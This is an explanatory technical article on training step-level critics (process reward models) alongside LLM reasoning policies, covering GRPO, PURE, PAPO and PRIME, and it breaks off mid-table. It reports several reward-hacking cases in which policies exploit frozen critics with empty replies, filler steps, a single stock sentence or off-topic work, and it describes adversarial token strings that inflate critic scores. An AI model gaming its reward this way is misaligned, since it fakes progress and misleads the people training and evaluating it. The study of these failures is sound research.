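# Training step-level critics online and adversarially alongside reasoning policies

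## How a step-level critic trains a reasoning model, and how it can fall behind

When a language model solves a math problem, it usually writes out its reasoning in steps before giving an answer. Developers improve such models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to write text like the high-scoring attempts. The model being trained is called the policy, and each complete solution sampled from it is called a rollout.

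Scores can come from an outcome check, which compares the final answer with a known answer or runs tests on a program, and ignores the steps. They can also come from a step-level critic, a second model that judges each step. A critic that gives every step a numerical score is called a process reward model, or PRM. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off between the two. An outcome check is reliable and hard to exploit, but it doesn't show which steps helped. A PRM gives finer feedback, but it is learned, so it can be biased, and a policy can learn to exploit it.

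Most PRMs learn from a fixed dataset and then stay frozen, as *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) notes. Meanwhile, the policy keeps changing, and after enough training it may write solutions unlike any in the critic's data. Several research groups have therefore tried to train the critic and the policy at the same time.

### One round of training

A common form of the training loop is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced along with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The policy samples a group of solutions to the same problem, 64 of them in that work. Each solution receives a reward, and the reward becomes an advantage, a measure of how much better the solution did than its group:

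advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The update then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it in solutions with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model, usually the model it started from. The group average serves as the baseline, which earlier methods trained a separate network to predict.

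The leave-one-out baseline is similar, but it compares each solution with the average of the others in its group and skips the division. PRIME, a method that retrains its critic while the policy trains, uses this version, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

Suppose the problem is to simplify 16/64, and the policy writes four solutions of two steps each. The scores in this example are invented.

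| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Outcome check | Outcome advantage | Critic's step scores | Step advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Divide both numbers by 16 | Answer 1/4 | 1 | +1 | 0.9, 0.9 | +2, +1 |
| B | Strike out the 6 in both numbers | Answer 1/4 | 1 | +1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0, +1 |
| C | Divide both numbers by 8, giving 2/8 | Answer 1/6 | 0 | −1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0, −1 |
| D | Divide both numbers by 4, giving 4/14 | Answer 1/3 | 0 | −1 | 0.1, 0.1 | −2, −1 |

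The outcome rewards average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so A and B both get +1. With the leave-one-out baseline, both would get 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The outcome check does not distinguish between them, although striking out the sixes is an invalid operation that gives the right answer here by luck.

*DeepSeekMath* normalises all the step scores in a group together. The eight scores in the table average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so 0.9 becomes +1 and 0.1 becomes −1. The advantage of a step is its own normalised score plus those of all the steps after it. The valid division in A now gets +2 and the lucky cancellation in B gets 0. As a side effect, the first step in C also gets 0 even though it is correct, because its advantage includes the −1 from the mistake that follows.

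Many methods use both signals. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds an advantage derived from its critic to the group-normalised outcome advantage. Adding the two columns in the table gives A's first step +3 and B's first step +1. Training would still reinforce B's bad cancellation, but only a third as strongly as A's valid division.

Solutions like B are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the first wrong step in solutions from twelve open Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (both Olympiad-level). An outcome check would have given all of these flawed solutions full reward.

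### Where step labels come from

A critic needs examples of good and bad steps to learn to score them, and the most direct way to get these is to have people label steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. Filtering left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, which make up the PRM800K dataset.

Fewer people can annotate solutions to harder problems. Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematics, gave them reference solutions, and had three of them annotate each solution. If the three disagreed, the team added a fourth annotator and then a fifth. It dropped the solution if no three of the five agreed, which removed about 30% of the solutions.

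The other common source of step labels is sampling, which replaces human annotators. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. It cuts a solution off after the step, has a language model write eight continuations, and checks their final answers. The hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the share that do, so three successes out of eight give 0.375.

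Training with step-by-step rewards from a critic trained on the hard labels raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Training with a reward model that scored only whole solutions raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%, respectively.

Continuation labels cost less than expert labels but still take a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues labelled around 440,000 solutions. If those solutions averaged six steps, sampling eight continuations per step would require about 21 million continuations.

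The labels are also noisy, as solution B shows. After the policy strikes out the sixes, only 1/4 is left, so nearly every continuation will reach the right answer and the invalid step will be labeled good. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to how the labels are defined. The success rate of continuations measures how likely a partial solution is to reach the right answer, which is what a value model estimates, whereas a PRM in the strict sense evaluates whether the step itself is correct.

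Both kinds of label describe solutions the policy wrote at one point in its training. After enough updates, the policy writes differently, so getting current labels requires paying the annotators or running the continuations again. *DeepSeekMath* describes an early attempt to keep the reward model current by sampling new solutions from the policy, building a new training set from them, and mixing in 10% of older data. Later methods reduce this work by deriving token scores from outcome labels alone, as in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024).

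### Unfamiliar text and a moving target

A critic can fall behind because the policy's text no longer resembles the data the critic was trained on, a problem known as distribution shift. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) reports that reward models lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. Reinforcement learning can change the format by itself, since a policy may come to write longer solutions, skip steps it used to spell out, or make subtler mistakes. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a critic that gives written advice to a policy acting in a simulated web shop. The frozen critic looked strong early on, but the policy it advised later improved more slowly and fell behind a policy whose critic kept training.

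The other route affects critics that predict success, and it can make them wrong about text they have seen before. The chance of reaching the right answer from a given prefix (the problem plus the steps written so far) depends on which policy continues it. If the starting policy succeeds 40% of the time from a prefix that sets up a quadratic equation correctly, the correct score for that prefix is 0.4. If training raises the success rate to 80%, the correct score for the same prefix becomes 0.8. Gao and colleagues give this dependence as a reason for refreshing their critic with recent rollouts. A critic that judges validity does not have this problem, because the correctness of an algebraic step does not depend on which policy continues the solution.

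One response is to deliberately choose the policy that continues from each step. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) rewards each step for how much it changes the chance of success, measured under a separate "prover" policy. Keeping the prover fixed would also keep the target fixed. But a strong prover can succeed from almost anywhere, so rewards based on its success rate may give credit to trivial steps.

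Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two kinds of error in one line. Let r be the critic's score for a prefix, q₁ the true success rate of the policy that produced the training labels, and q₂ the true success rate of the policy now in use. Then:

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The first bracket is PRM uncertainty, the critic's error about the labelling policy, which it learned from. The second is policy uncertainty, the error that comes from the change of policy. Suppose the critic gives a prefix a score of 0.80, while the labelling policy succeeds from it 70% of the time and the current policy 45% of the time. The total error is 0.35, of which 0.10 is PRM uncertainty and 0.25 is policy uncertainty. More data from the labelling policy could reduce only the PRM uncertainty.

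Qiao and colleagues looked for both terms in a critic for problems that combine images and text, built on the 8-billion-parameter model InternVL3-8B. Its errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of held-out problems but were substantially larger on a geometry dataset excluded from its training. The team then had a weaker 2-billion-parameter model continue each prefix 16 times, and the critic's scores exceeded the true success rates on both familiar and unfamiliar problems.

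Their experiments involve choosing among answers at test time, without training a policy, which affects how the result applies to training. They label with a strong policy and use the scores with a weaker one, so the scores come out too high. During successful reinforcement learning, the policy gets stronger, so the second bracket will usually be negative. If the current policy in the example succeeded 90% of the time, the total error would be 0.10 − 0.20, or −0.10. The two terms can also cancel, making the score look accurate even though it contains both errors. When the score is too low, their remedy, which shifts weight toward lower predictions, would tend to lower it further.

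A critic's errors harm training mainly when they differ from step to step. If the policy has become much better at algebra and no better at geometry, an old critic will underrate prefixes that lead into algebra, and the update will steer the policy away from them. An error of the same size on every step would do little harm, because subtracting the group average removes it.

### Measuring whether a critic keeps pace

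A critic keeps pace if its accuracy on the current policy's steps holds steady or rises as the policy changes. It has collapsed if that accuracy falls to chance or if it gives the same verdict regardless of the input. Four measurements are relevant here.

Accuracy on whole solutions is the easiest to measure, because the outcome check supplies the labels during training. Researchers either count how often the critic's overall score correctly classifies a solution as right or wrong, or have the critic pick the best of several solutions and count how often its pick is right. The first method can mislead when most solutions fall into one class. For example, if the policy solves 90% of its problems, a critic that approves everything is 90% accurate.

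Measuring a critic's accuracy on individual steps requires solutions with marked errors, such as those in ProcessBench. In this benchmark, a critic must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The critic's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on fully correct ones, so a critic that approves everything scores zero.

Recall on wrong steps, the share of actual errors that the critic catches, should be reported separately. Zhang and colleagues trained a critic on the *Math-Shepherd* data and tested it on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench. It accepted 95.0% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 4.0% of the faulty ones. The critic had not been trained with reinforcement learning, yet it already gave nearly every solution to these problems the same verdict.

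The last measurement is the gap between the critic's average score and the policy's true accuracy. If the score rises during training but the outcome check shows no gain, the policy is probably reward hacking, which means raising the score without reasoning better.

A critic that chooses well among whole solutions may still judge individual steps poorly. Zhang and colleagues trained critics on four sets of step labels and tested each critic in two ways. In the best-of-8 test, the critic chose among eight solutions from one 7-billion-parameter model, and its score was the average accuracy over seven test sets.

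| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judgments by a language model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human marking (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The critics' best-of-8 results are within 1.6 points of each other, and a simple majority vote among the eight answers beats them all at 66.2. Their step-level F1 scores span almost 28 points, and the critic that did best on whole solutions ranked third on steps.

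Best-of-8 doesn't penalize a critic for overlooking bad steps as long as the answer is right, and a strict critic may score lower because it rejects solutions that reach the right answer through bad steps. Zhang and colleagues also found that several published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses. That step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs were largely scoring the answer rather than the reasoning.

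ProcessBench's solutions come from a fixed set of models, so a steady F1 score during training shows that the critic still judges those solutions about as well as before, but not how well it judges the policy's current outputs. Measuring that would require new step labels on the policy's latest rollouts, which most online methods are designed to avoid collecting.

### Two ways to keep training the critic

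One design trains the critic on the solutions the policy has just written, either after each batch of rollouts or at longer intervals, usually with the outcome check as the only source of labels. This keeps the critic's data close to the policy's current text and, for a critic that predicts success, updates the target as the policy changes. However, as the policy improves, the critic has fewer mistakes to learn from, because wrong answers become rare and a wrong step in a solution with a right answer is recorded as part of a success.

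The other design trains the critic against a generator that learns to turn correct steps into wrong ones that the critic misses. The generator can keep producing errors after the policy has stopped making many, and the training data record where each error is. But a critic can become very good at catching the generator's errors and still miss the policy's mistakes.

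## What happens when the critic stays fixed

Retraining a critic takes compute and adds a second model that can fail, so it is only worthwhile if it outperforms a frozen critic. Early results with frozen critics were poor. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reported that policies trained on PRM scores learned to write nonsense or unnecessary steps. It proposed a Clip mechanism to stop the policy from exploiting the PRM and a Delta mechanism to keep the total reward bounded. Later work measured how easily a policy can exploit a frozen PRM and found stronger fixes.

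### Testing PRMs under pressure

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three open PRMs: Skywork-o1-Open-PRM in 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. In their first test, which involved no training, they had GPT-4o alter ProcessBench problems and solutions in eight ways and measured how much the PRMs' scores changed. Four alterations affected only the wording, so the scores should have stayed the same. The other four broke the reasoning or its connection to the problem, so the scores should have dropped sharply.

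| Alteration | Average change, Qwen 7B | Average change, Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the problem | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| A false assumption in the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| A different problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No problem at all | −0.07 | −0.20 |

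Both PRMs were insensitive to wording, as they should be. But a false assumption lowered a solution's Skywork score by only 0.15, and Qwen's score hardly changed when the problem was missing. The paper is inconsistent about the test that substitutes a different problem. According to its text, Skywork catches the mismatch and Qwen misses it, but Qwen's average score drops more.

The second test used the PRMs' gradients to search for short strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The team ran the search on eight solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, then tried the strings on eight solutions from the 2025 AIME. A 100-token string raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and Qwen's fell from 0.287 to 0.245.

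The third test was reinforcement learning. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the AIME 2024 problems, using PRM scores as the only reward and the outcome check only to monitor accuracy. In one run, the reward was Skywork-1.5B's score for the last step. It climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. In the other run, the reward was the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that had held up best against the gradient search. It reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so no step gets a low score.

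To find out what the policy in the Skywork run had learned, the team rephrased its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing the trained policy's solutions lowered it to 0.472. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, which the team attributes to style. Accuracy barely rose, so the remaining 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning.

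Rephrasing had lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02 in the first test. That test used the larger Skywork model, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a policy can find a sensitivity to style that a fixed set of alterations doesn't reveal.

The flat accuracy in the Skywork run is weaker evidence than it looks. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy can solve almost no AIME problems to begin with, and the team did not train a matching policy on the outcome check to test whether a better reward would have helped. The Qwen run doesn't depend on that comparison, because its policy stopped attempting the problems.

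### Adding step scores or taking the lowest

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame much of this kind of failure on how training combines the step scores. Training usually sums the scores from each step onward, so a policy can raise its total by adding steps that score well, even if they contribute nothing. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest of these scores instead.

Solutions A and C to the 16/64 problem from the previous section show the difference. A is correct, while C makes a valid division and then gives a wrong answer. Suppose the policy can also write empty steps, such as "Let us look at the fraction carefully", and the critic gives each one a score of 0.9.

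| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| C with three empty steps in front | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Three empty steps and no answer | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

Padding makes the wrong solution score twice as high as the correct one under the sum, but it doesn't change the score under the minimum. The minimum rule still has a gap, shown in the last row, where a response that never attempts the problem ties with the correct solution because it has no bad step.

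PURE credits the worst step and every step before it with the lowest score, and credits later steps with zero. In practice, it rescales the scores and leaves the rest of the training code alone:

new score = old score × exp(−old score / T) / sum of exp(−score / T) over all steps

Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1. At that value, the wrong step in the padded solution keeps almost all of its 0.1 score, while each 0.9 score shrinks to about 0.0003. The new scores total about 0.10 with or without the padding.

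The team trained its own PRM on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems. Some runs also had an outcome check on a tenth of the problems. The accuracies below are averages over five math benchmarks.

| Reward | Combination rule | Average accuracy | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 39.5 | – |
| Outcome check on all problems | – | 48.3 | Stable |
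| PRM only | Sum | About 30 at step 80 | Collapse at step 25 |
| PRM, outcome check on 10% | Sum | About 30 at step 80 | Collapse at step 25 |
| PRM only | Minimum | 49.3 | Reward hacking at step 270 |
| PRM, outcome check on 10% | Minimum | 53.3 | Stable |

The minimum rule clearly prevented the early collapse, but its advantage over the outcome check is less certain. The five benchmark scores listed for the PRM-only run average 48.3, not the reported 49.3, which would put it level with the outcome check. Most of the lead in the last row comes from AMC23, a test of only 40 problems, where accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 60.0% for the outcome check. The combined reward also scored higher with two other starting models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points. Runs that used the PRM needed about 30% as many training steps to match the outcome check's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

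Cheng and colleagues analyse a nine-step solution in which three planning steps precede six steps of flawed work. Summing the step scores made the planning more likely and the flawed work less likely, so the policy learned to plan without solving the problem. The minimum rule lowered the probability of all nine steps, with the largest drop for the first wrong step.

The hacking at step 270 was the kind shown in the last row of the 16/64 table. The policy began to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to return nothing, and the PRM scored these replies highly. This kind of PRM scores steps from left to right without access to later ones, so it can't tell that the solution ends there. The same PRM had an F1 score of 57.5 on ProcessBench, a point above the best PRM in that benchmark's original results. ProcessBench contains attempted solutions, so a high score on it doesn't show that a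 PRM can correctly score replies that aren't attempts.

Every run that relied on the PRM alone ended in reward hacking, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that this is inevitable in that setting. They recommend retraining the PRM along with the policy as future work. Checking outcomes on 10% of problems prevented the empty replies, but when they doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in a run on Qwen2.5-7B, long, repetitive solutions with correct answers began to pass the outcome check. Within five updates the policy learned to repeat itself, and training collapsed at step 365.

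### The same rule with other critics

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) tested the inevitability claim with PURE's code and two PRMs of their own. They trained both from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same PRM800K solutions. The supervised PRM learned from the human labels. The unsupervised PRM used no labels and learned to predict the first-error positions that were most plausible under the language model's own probabilities, judged over several solutions at once. They ran each combination of policy and reward three times.

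With PRM scores as the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B hacked the supervised PRM in fewer than 50 iterations, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did so after several hundred. With the unsupervised PRM, both models completed all 532 iterations and showed no sign of hacking. Averaged over three benchmarks, the 7B model scored 54.3, compared with 52.6 when trained on the outcome check, and the 1.5B model scored 47.3, compared with 43.2. A frozen critic used alone can therefore beat the outcome check as a reward, at least over a run of this length.

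The result did not carry over to Qwen2.5-7B, which has no specialised mathematical training. It hacked the supervised PRM after about 30 iterations by producing empty or meaningless text. It hacked the unsupervised PRM after about 100 iterations by writing a sensible first step and then stopping. An outcome check on 10% of the problems did not reliably protect the supervised PRM, as hacking still occurred in at least one run with each of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

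Before training, the two PRMs were about equally good at choosing the best of eight solutions, averaging 60.0 and 60.1 over the same three benchmarks. Gadetsky and colleagues have not established why one is so much harder to exploit. In co-training research, a frozen critic may therefore be a weak or a strong baseline depending on how it was made, and a best-of-8 test won't show which.

### Comparing only the correct solutions

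PURE changes how scores combine within a solution, while PAPO (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes which solutions the critic compares. PAPO's frozen critic is GPT-OSS-20B, a general language model that reads the whole solution alongside a reference solution and gives it a single grade, so it is not strictly step-level. The grade is 0 for fatally flawed reasoning, 0.5 for minor problems or 1 for fully correct work.

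With these grades as the only reward, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. The solutions then grew longer while accuracy stalled. After step 600, accuracy dropped from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, and the reward eventually reached its maximum of 1.0. After the collapse, all three sampled solutions to one number theory problem began properly, then switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors and gave its answer. The judge was given the original problem, so a critic may reward tidy work on a different problem even when its input includes the right one.

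PAPO computes two advantages and adds them. The first is the ordinary GRPO advantage from the outcome check. The second comes from normalising the judge's grades over only the solutions with correct answers, and is zero for all other solutions. In the 16/64 example, suppose the judge gives A a 1, gives B (the lucky cancellation) a 0, and mistakenly gives C a 1 and D a 0.

| Solution | Outcome advantage | Grade | Advantage from grades alone | PAPO's process advantage | PAPO's total |
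|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| B | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| D | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If the grades were the only reward, training would reinforce C because of the judge's mistake. PAPO does not use C's grade because C's answer is wrong. PAPO also stops reinforcing B.

The second advantage matters most late in training. When all the solutions in a group are correct, the outcome advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. With the outcome check alone, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. PAPO kept it at about 44%.

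Tan and colleagues report a peak of 51.3% on OlympiadBench for PAPO, against 46.3% for the outcome check alone. By the end of training, the outcome-only policy had fallen to 43.0%, widening the gap to 8.3 points. Multiplying the grade by the outcome reward also gives wrong answers no credit, but it reached only 46.7%. Normalising the grades over the whole group reached 49.6%.

The team also tested whether any score that varied among correct solutions would suffice. Random grades peaked at 42.4% and ended at 37.4%, below the outcome check. Rewarding length among correct solutions peaked at 47.0% and ended at 40.5%. The content of the grades evidently matters, and a better judge helps further. GPT-OSS-120B with a five-level scale raised the peak to 54.7%.

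The judge's grades matched the majority verdict of three human annotators on 94.6% of 332 solutions with correct answers. But those solutions came from the policy before training, so the figure doesn't show whether the judge stayed accurate as the policy changed. One correct solution can still get a better grade than another because of its presentation, and PAPO's solutions did grow to about 4,600 tokens, although accuracy rose as they lengthened.

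### Shaping that preserves the best policy

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two later extensions of potential-based reward shaping to PRMs. Potential-based reward shaping comes from an older branch of reinforcement learning and adds intermediate rewards in a form that provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

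The simpler one subtracts the solution's average step score from each of its step scores:

shaped score = step score − average step score in the same solution

The shaped scores of any solution add up to zero, so its total reward comes only from the outcome check. In the padded version of C, the average step score is 0.74, so the four steps that scored 0.9 become +0.16 each and the wrong step becomes −0.64, for a total of zero. More padding would change the individual values but not the total. The other method lowers the step rewards of wrong solutions and raises those of correct ones where necessary, so that a wrong solution can't earn more than a correct one.

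The guarantee covers which policies are best, but not whether or how quickly training finds one. It also depends on the outcome check, without which every solution would have a total reward of zero and there would be nothing to optimise.

The subtraction method also cannot make the policy prefer A to B in the end, because both have correct answers and therefore the same total. Under the summing rule, the first step of any solution receives only the outcome reward, because the solution's shaped scores sum to zero. B's invalid cancellation is its first step, so it receives no penalty. PAPO deliberately gives up this kind of neutrality to favour sound reasoning among correct solutions.

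Forbes and colleagues checked their methods on about 84,000 existing solutions with labelled steps, without training a policy. When they added the raw step labels to the outcome reward, 44.8% of all solutions were correct but ranked below the top solution to the same problem, and 3.2% were wrong but ranked at the top. The older Delta mechanism cut the first figure to 0.6% but raised the second to 13.5%. The two new methods each reduced both figures to zero. This confirms that the corrected rewards rank solutions as the proof requires, but whether they help a policy learn remains untested.

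### The baseline for co-training

These repairs require little extra computation. PURE rescales a few numbers, the simpler shaping method subtracts an average, and PAPO changes only the normalisation once the judge has graded the solutions. A co-training method that beats a frozen critic with summed scores may have gained nothing from updating the critic, since replacing the sum with a minimum might have helped as much. The informative comparison gives the frozen critic the same starting weights and outcome check as the updated critic, and the best available rule for using its scores. The experiments on PRIME and on IPVRM, another method that updates its critic online, both include a frozen critic.

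Many of the worst failures happened without an outcome check. The two AIME runs, PURE's run that failed at step 270, and the judge-only run that fell to 2.4% all trained without one as a reward. Most co-training experiments keep an outcome check throughout, so those collapses are the wrong baseline for them. PAPO, which applies the check to every solution, is a closer comparison, as are PURE's runs with partial checks.

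None of these studies measured the frozen critic's accuracy on the policy's steps as training went on, so their results don't show which errors grew as the policy changed and which were there from the start. At least some were there from the start, since the scores from Qwen's PRM hardly changed when the problem was missing, before any policy had trained against it. Updating the critic can correct such a flaw only if the new labels expose it. An outcome check would expose the empty replies, because they contain no correct answer, but it would label a padded solution with the right answer a success.

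## PRIME: step rewards relearned from the policy's own answers

PRIME keeps its critic current without collecting new step labels. It trains the critic only on the results of the outcome check and uses the critic to derive a reward for every token. Cui, Yuan and colleagues described the method in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* in February 2025 and revised the paper that September.

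### A token reward from two language models

PRIME relies on the implicit process reward, which Lifan Yuan and colleagues introduced in December 2024 in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. The critic is an ordinary language model with no special output for scores. Its judgment of a solution comes from comparing the probability it gives the text with the probability a reference model gives the same text:

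r(solution) = β × log(critic's probability of the solution / reference model's probability of the solution)

Here β is a scaling constant and the logarithm is natural. The reward is positive when the critic assigns the solution a higher probability than the reference model does.

Training treats r as a prediction of whether the answer is right. The sigmoid function, σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e^−r), converts r to a number between 0 and 1, and the cross-entropy loss compares that number with a label of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one:

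loss = −[label × log σ(r) + (1 − label) × log(1 − σ(r))]

Lowering this loss makes the critic more likely to write right solutions and less likely to write wrong ones.

A language model's probability for a whole solution is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so r splits exactly into one term per token:

token reward = β × log(critic's probability of the token / reference model's probability of the token)

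Both teams set β to 0.05. If a token has a probability of 0.6 under the critic and 0.3 under the reference model, the ratio is 2 and the reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. Swapping the two probabilities would give −0.035, and equal probabilities would give zero.

Individual tokens aren't labeled as good or bad, so the loss pushes up the log-probability of every token in a right solution with the same weight, and pushes down that of every token in a wrong one. Tokens end up with different rewards because the same phrases recur across solutions. A phrase that appears equally often in right and wrong solutions gets pushed both ways, so its reward stays near zero, while a phrase found mostly in wrong solutions gets a negative reward.

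Solution B to the 16/64 problem strikes out the sixes and gets 1/4 by luck. Because the answer is correct, training on its label leads the critic to favour the cancellation. But striking out the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3, so a critic that sees enough problems could learn to score such cancellations low.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* also proves what the running total of token rewards means partway through a solution:

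running total = β × log(average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's possible continuations)

The proof uses the fact that e^(r/β) is the product of all the token ratios. Suppose the ratios so far multiply to 2 and there are two possible next tokens. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the critic gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Their ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, which average to 1 under the reference model, so the expected product is still 2. The same holds at every later token because the critic's probabilities sum to one.

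The running total is therefore a kind of average of the final reward over the reference model's possible continuations. With a very large β, it approaches the ordinary average, as in *Math-Shepherd*'s soft labels. With β close to zero, it approaches the reward of the best continuation, as in its hard labels.

This identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that the critic's scores for partial solutions are consistent with its scores for complete ones, but both could be wrong.

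Because probabilities must sum to one, there is also a limit on how high the scores can go. Suppose the reference model solves a problem half the time, and the critic moves all its probability onto the right solutions, scaling each by the same factor. Each right solution becomes twice as likely, so its r is only 0.035 and σ(r) is about 0.51, far from the label of 1. The scores of wrong solutions can fall well below zero. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can't reach its minimum, but argue that the resulting offset is the same for all solutions to a problem and cancels when PRIME compares them.

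Yuan's team tested the idea by having critics choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from each of three models. The cross-entropy critic's choices were right 48.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for the team's own version of *Math-Shepherd*, which used about 39 times as much compute for data and training. However, an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that ranked solutions by its own probabilities reached 45.8%, so reward training added less than three points. Adding *Math-Shepherd* step labels to a related implicit critic did not improve it.

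### The training loop

Cui's team started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base and fine-tuned it on about 230,000 worked answers to obtain Eurus-2-7B-SFT. Copies of this model serve as the policy, the critic and the reference model, and the reference copy never changes. Each iteration then runs as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. The outcome check scores them, giving each program the share of tests it passes.
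3. A filter discards problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
4. The critic and the reference model compute the token rewards of the remaining solutions.
5. The critic trains on those solutions and their outcome labels.
6. The policy trains on advantages that combine the outcome rewards with the token rewards from stage 4.

The project's code page, *PRIME* (2025), gives the filter's range as 20% to 80% accuracy. With four solutions per problem, a math problem stays only if one, two or three are right, so every math problem that reaches the critic has both right and wrong answers, even late in training. This partly solves the shortage of mistakes as the policy improves, but the filter also removes flawed solutions to problems the policy always answers correctly.

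The token rewards come from the critic before its current update. The team also tried rescoring the solutions after the update. The critic's accuracy on them rose, as expected, since it had just trained on them, but the policy's training reward barely changed.

On the first iteration, the critic and the reference model are identical, so every ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and every token gets a reward of zero. The policy's first update therefore depends on the outcome check alone, and the critic gains influence only as training moves it away from the reference model. This is why PRIME doesn't need a separate stage to prepare the critic.

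The advantage of a token has two parts, both with a leave-one-out baseline:

advantage = sum over this token and all later ones of (token reward − average token reward in the other solutions) + (outcome reward − average outcome reward of the other solutions)

The formula can also make later rewards count for less, but this example leaves that out. In the 16/64 example, the outcome part for solution A is 0.67. Suppose A has 200 tokens left with an average reward of 0.001, and tokens in the other solutions average −0.001. Each remaining token then contributes 0.002, for a total of 0.40, and the advantage is 1.07. With only ten tokens left, the advantage would be 0.69. Each token's reward is much smaller than the outcome part, but over a long solution the rewards can add up to a similar size.

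The sum also depends on length. The baseline in this example is negative, so a filler token with a reward of zero still adds 0.001, and 400 of them would add another 0.40. Cheng and colleagues blamed a similar gain from padding for the early collapse of their runs with summed PRM scores. Cui's team reports no such collapse, but PRIME both retrains the critic and applies the outcome check to every problem, so its stability can't be credited to the retraining alone.

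### Gains over the outcome check

The main experiment compared PRIME with the same leave-one-out method using only outcome rewards. Scores are percentages on five math and two programming benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Outcome only, step 240 | PRIME, step 240 | PRIME, step 592 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
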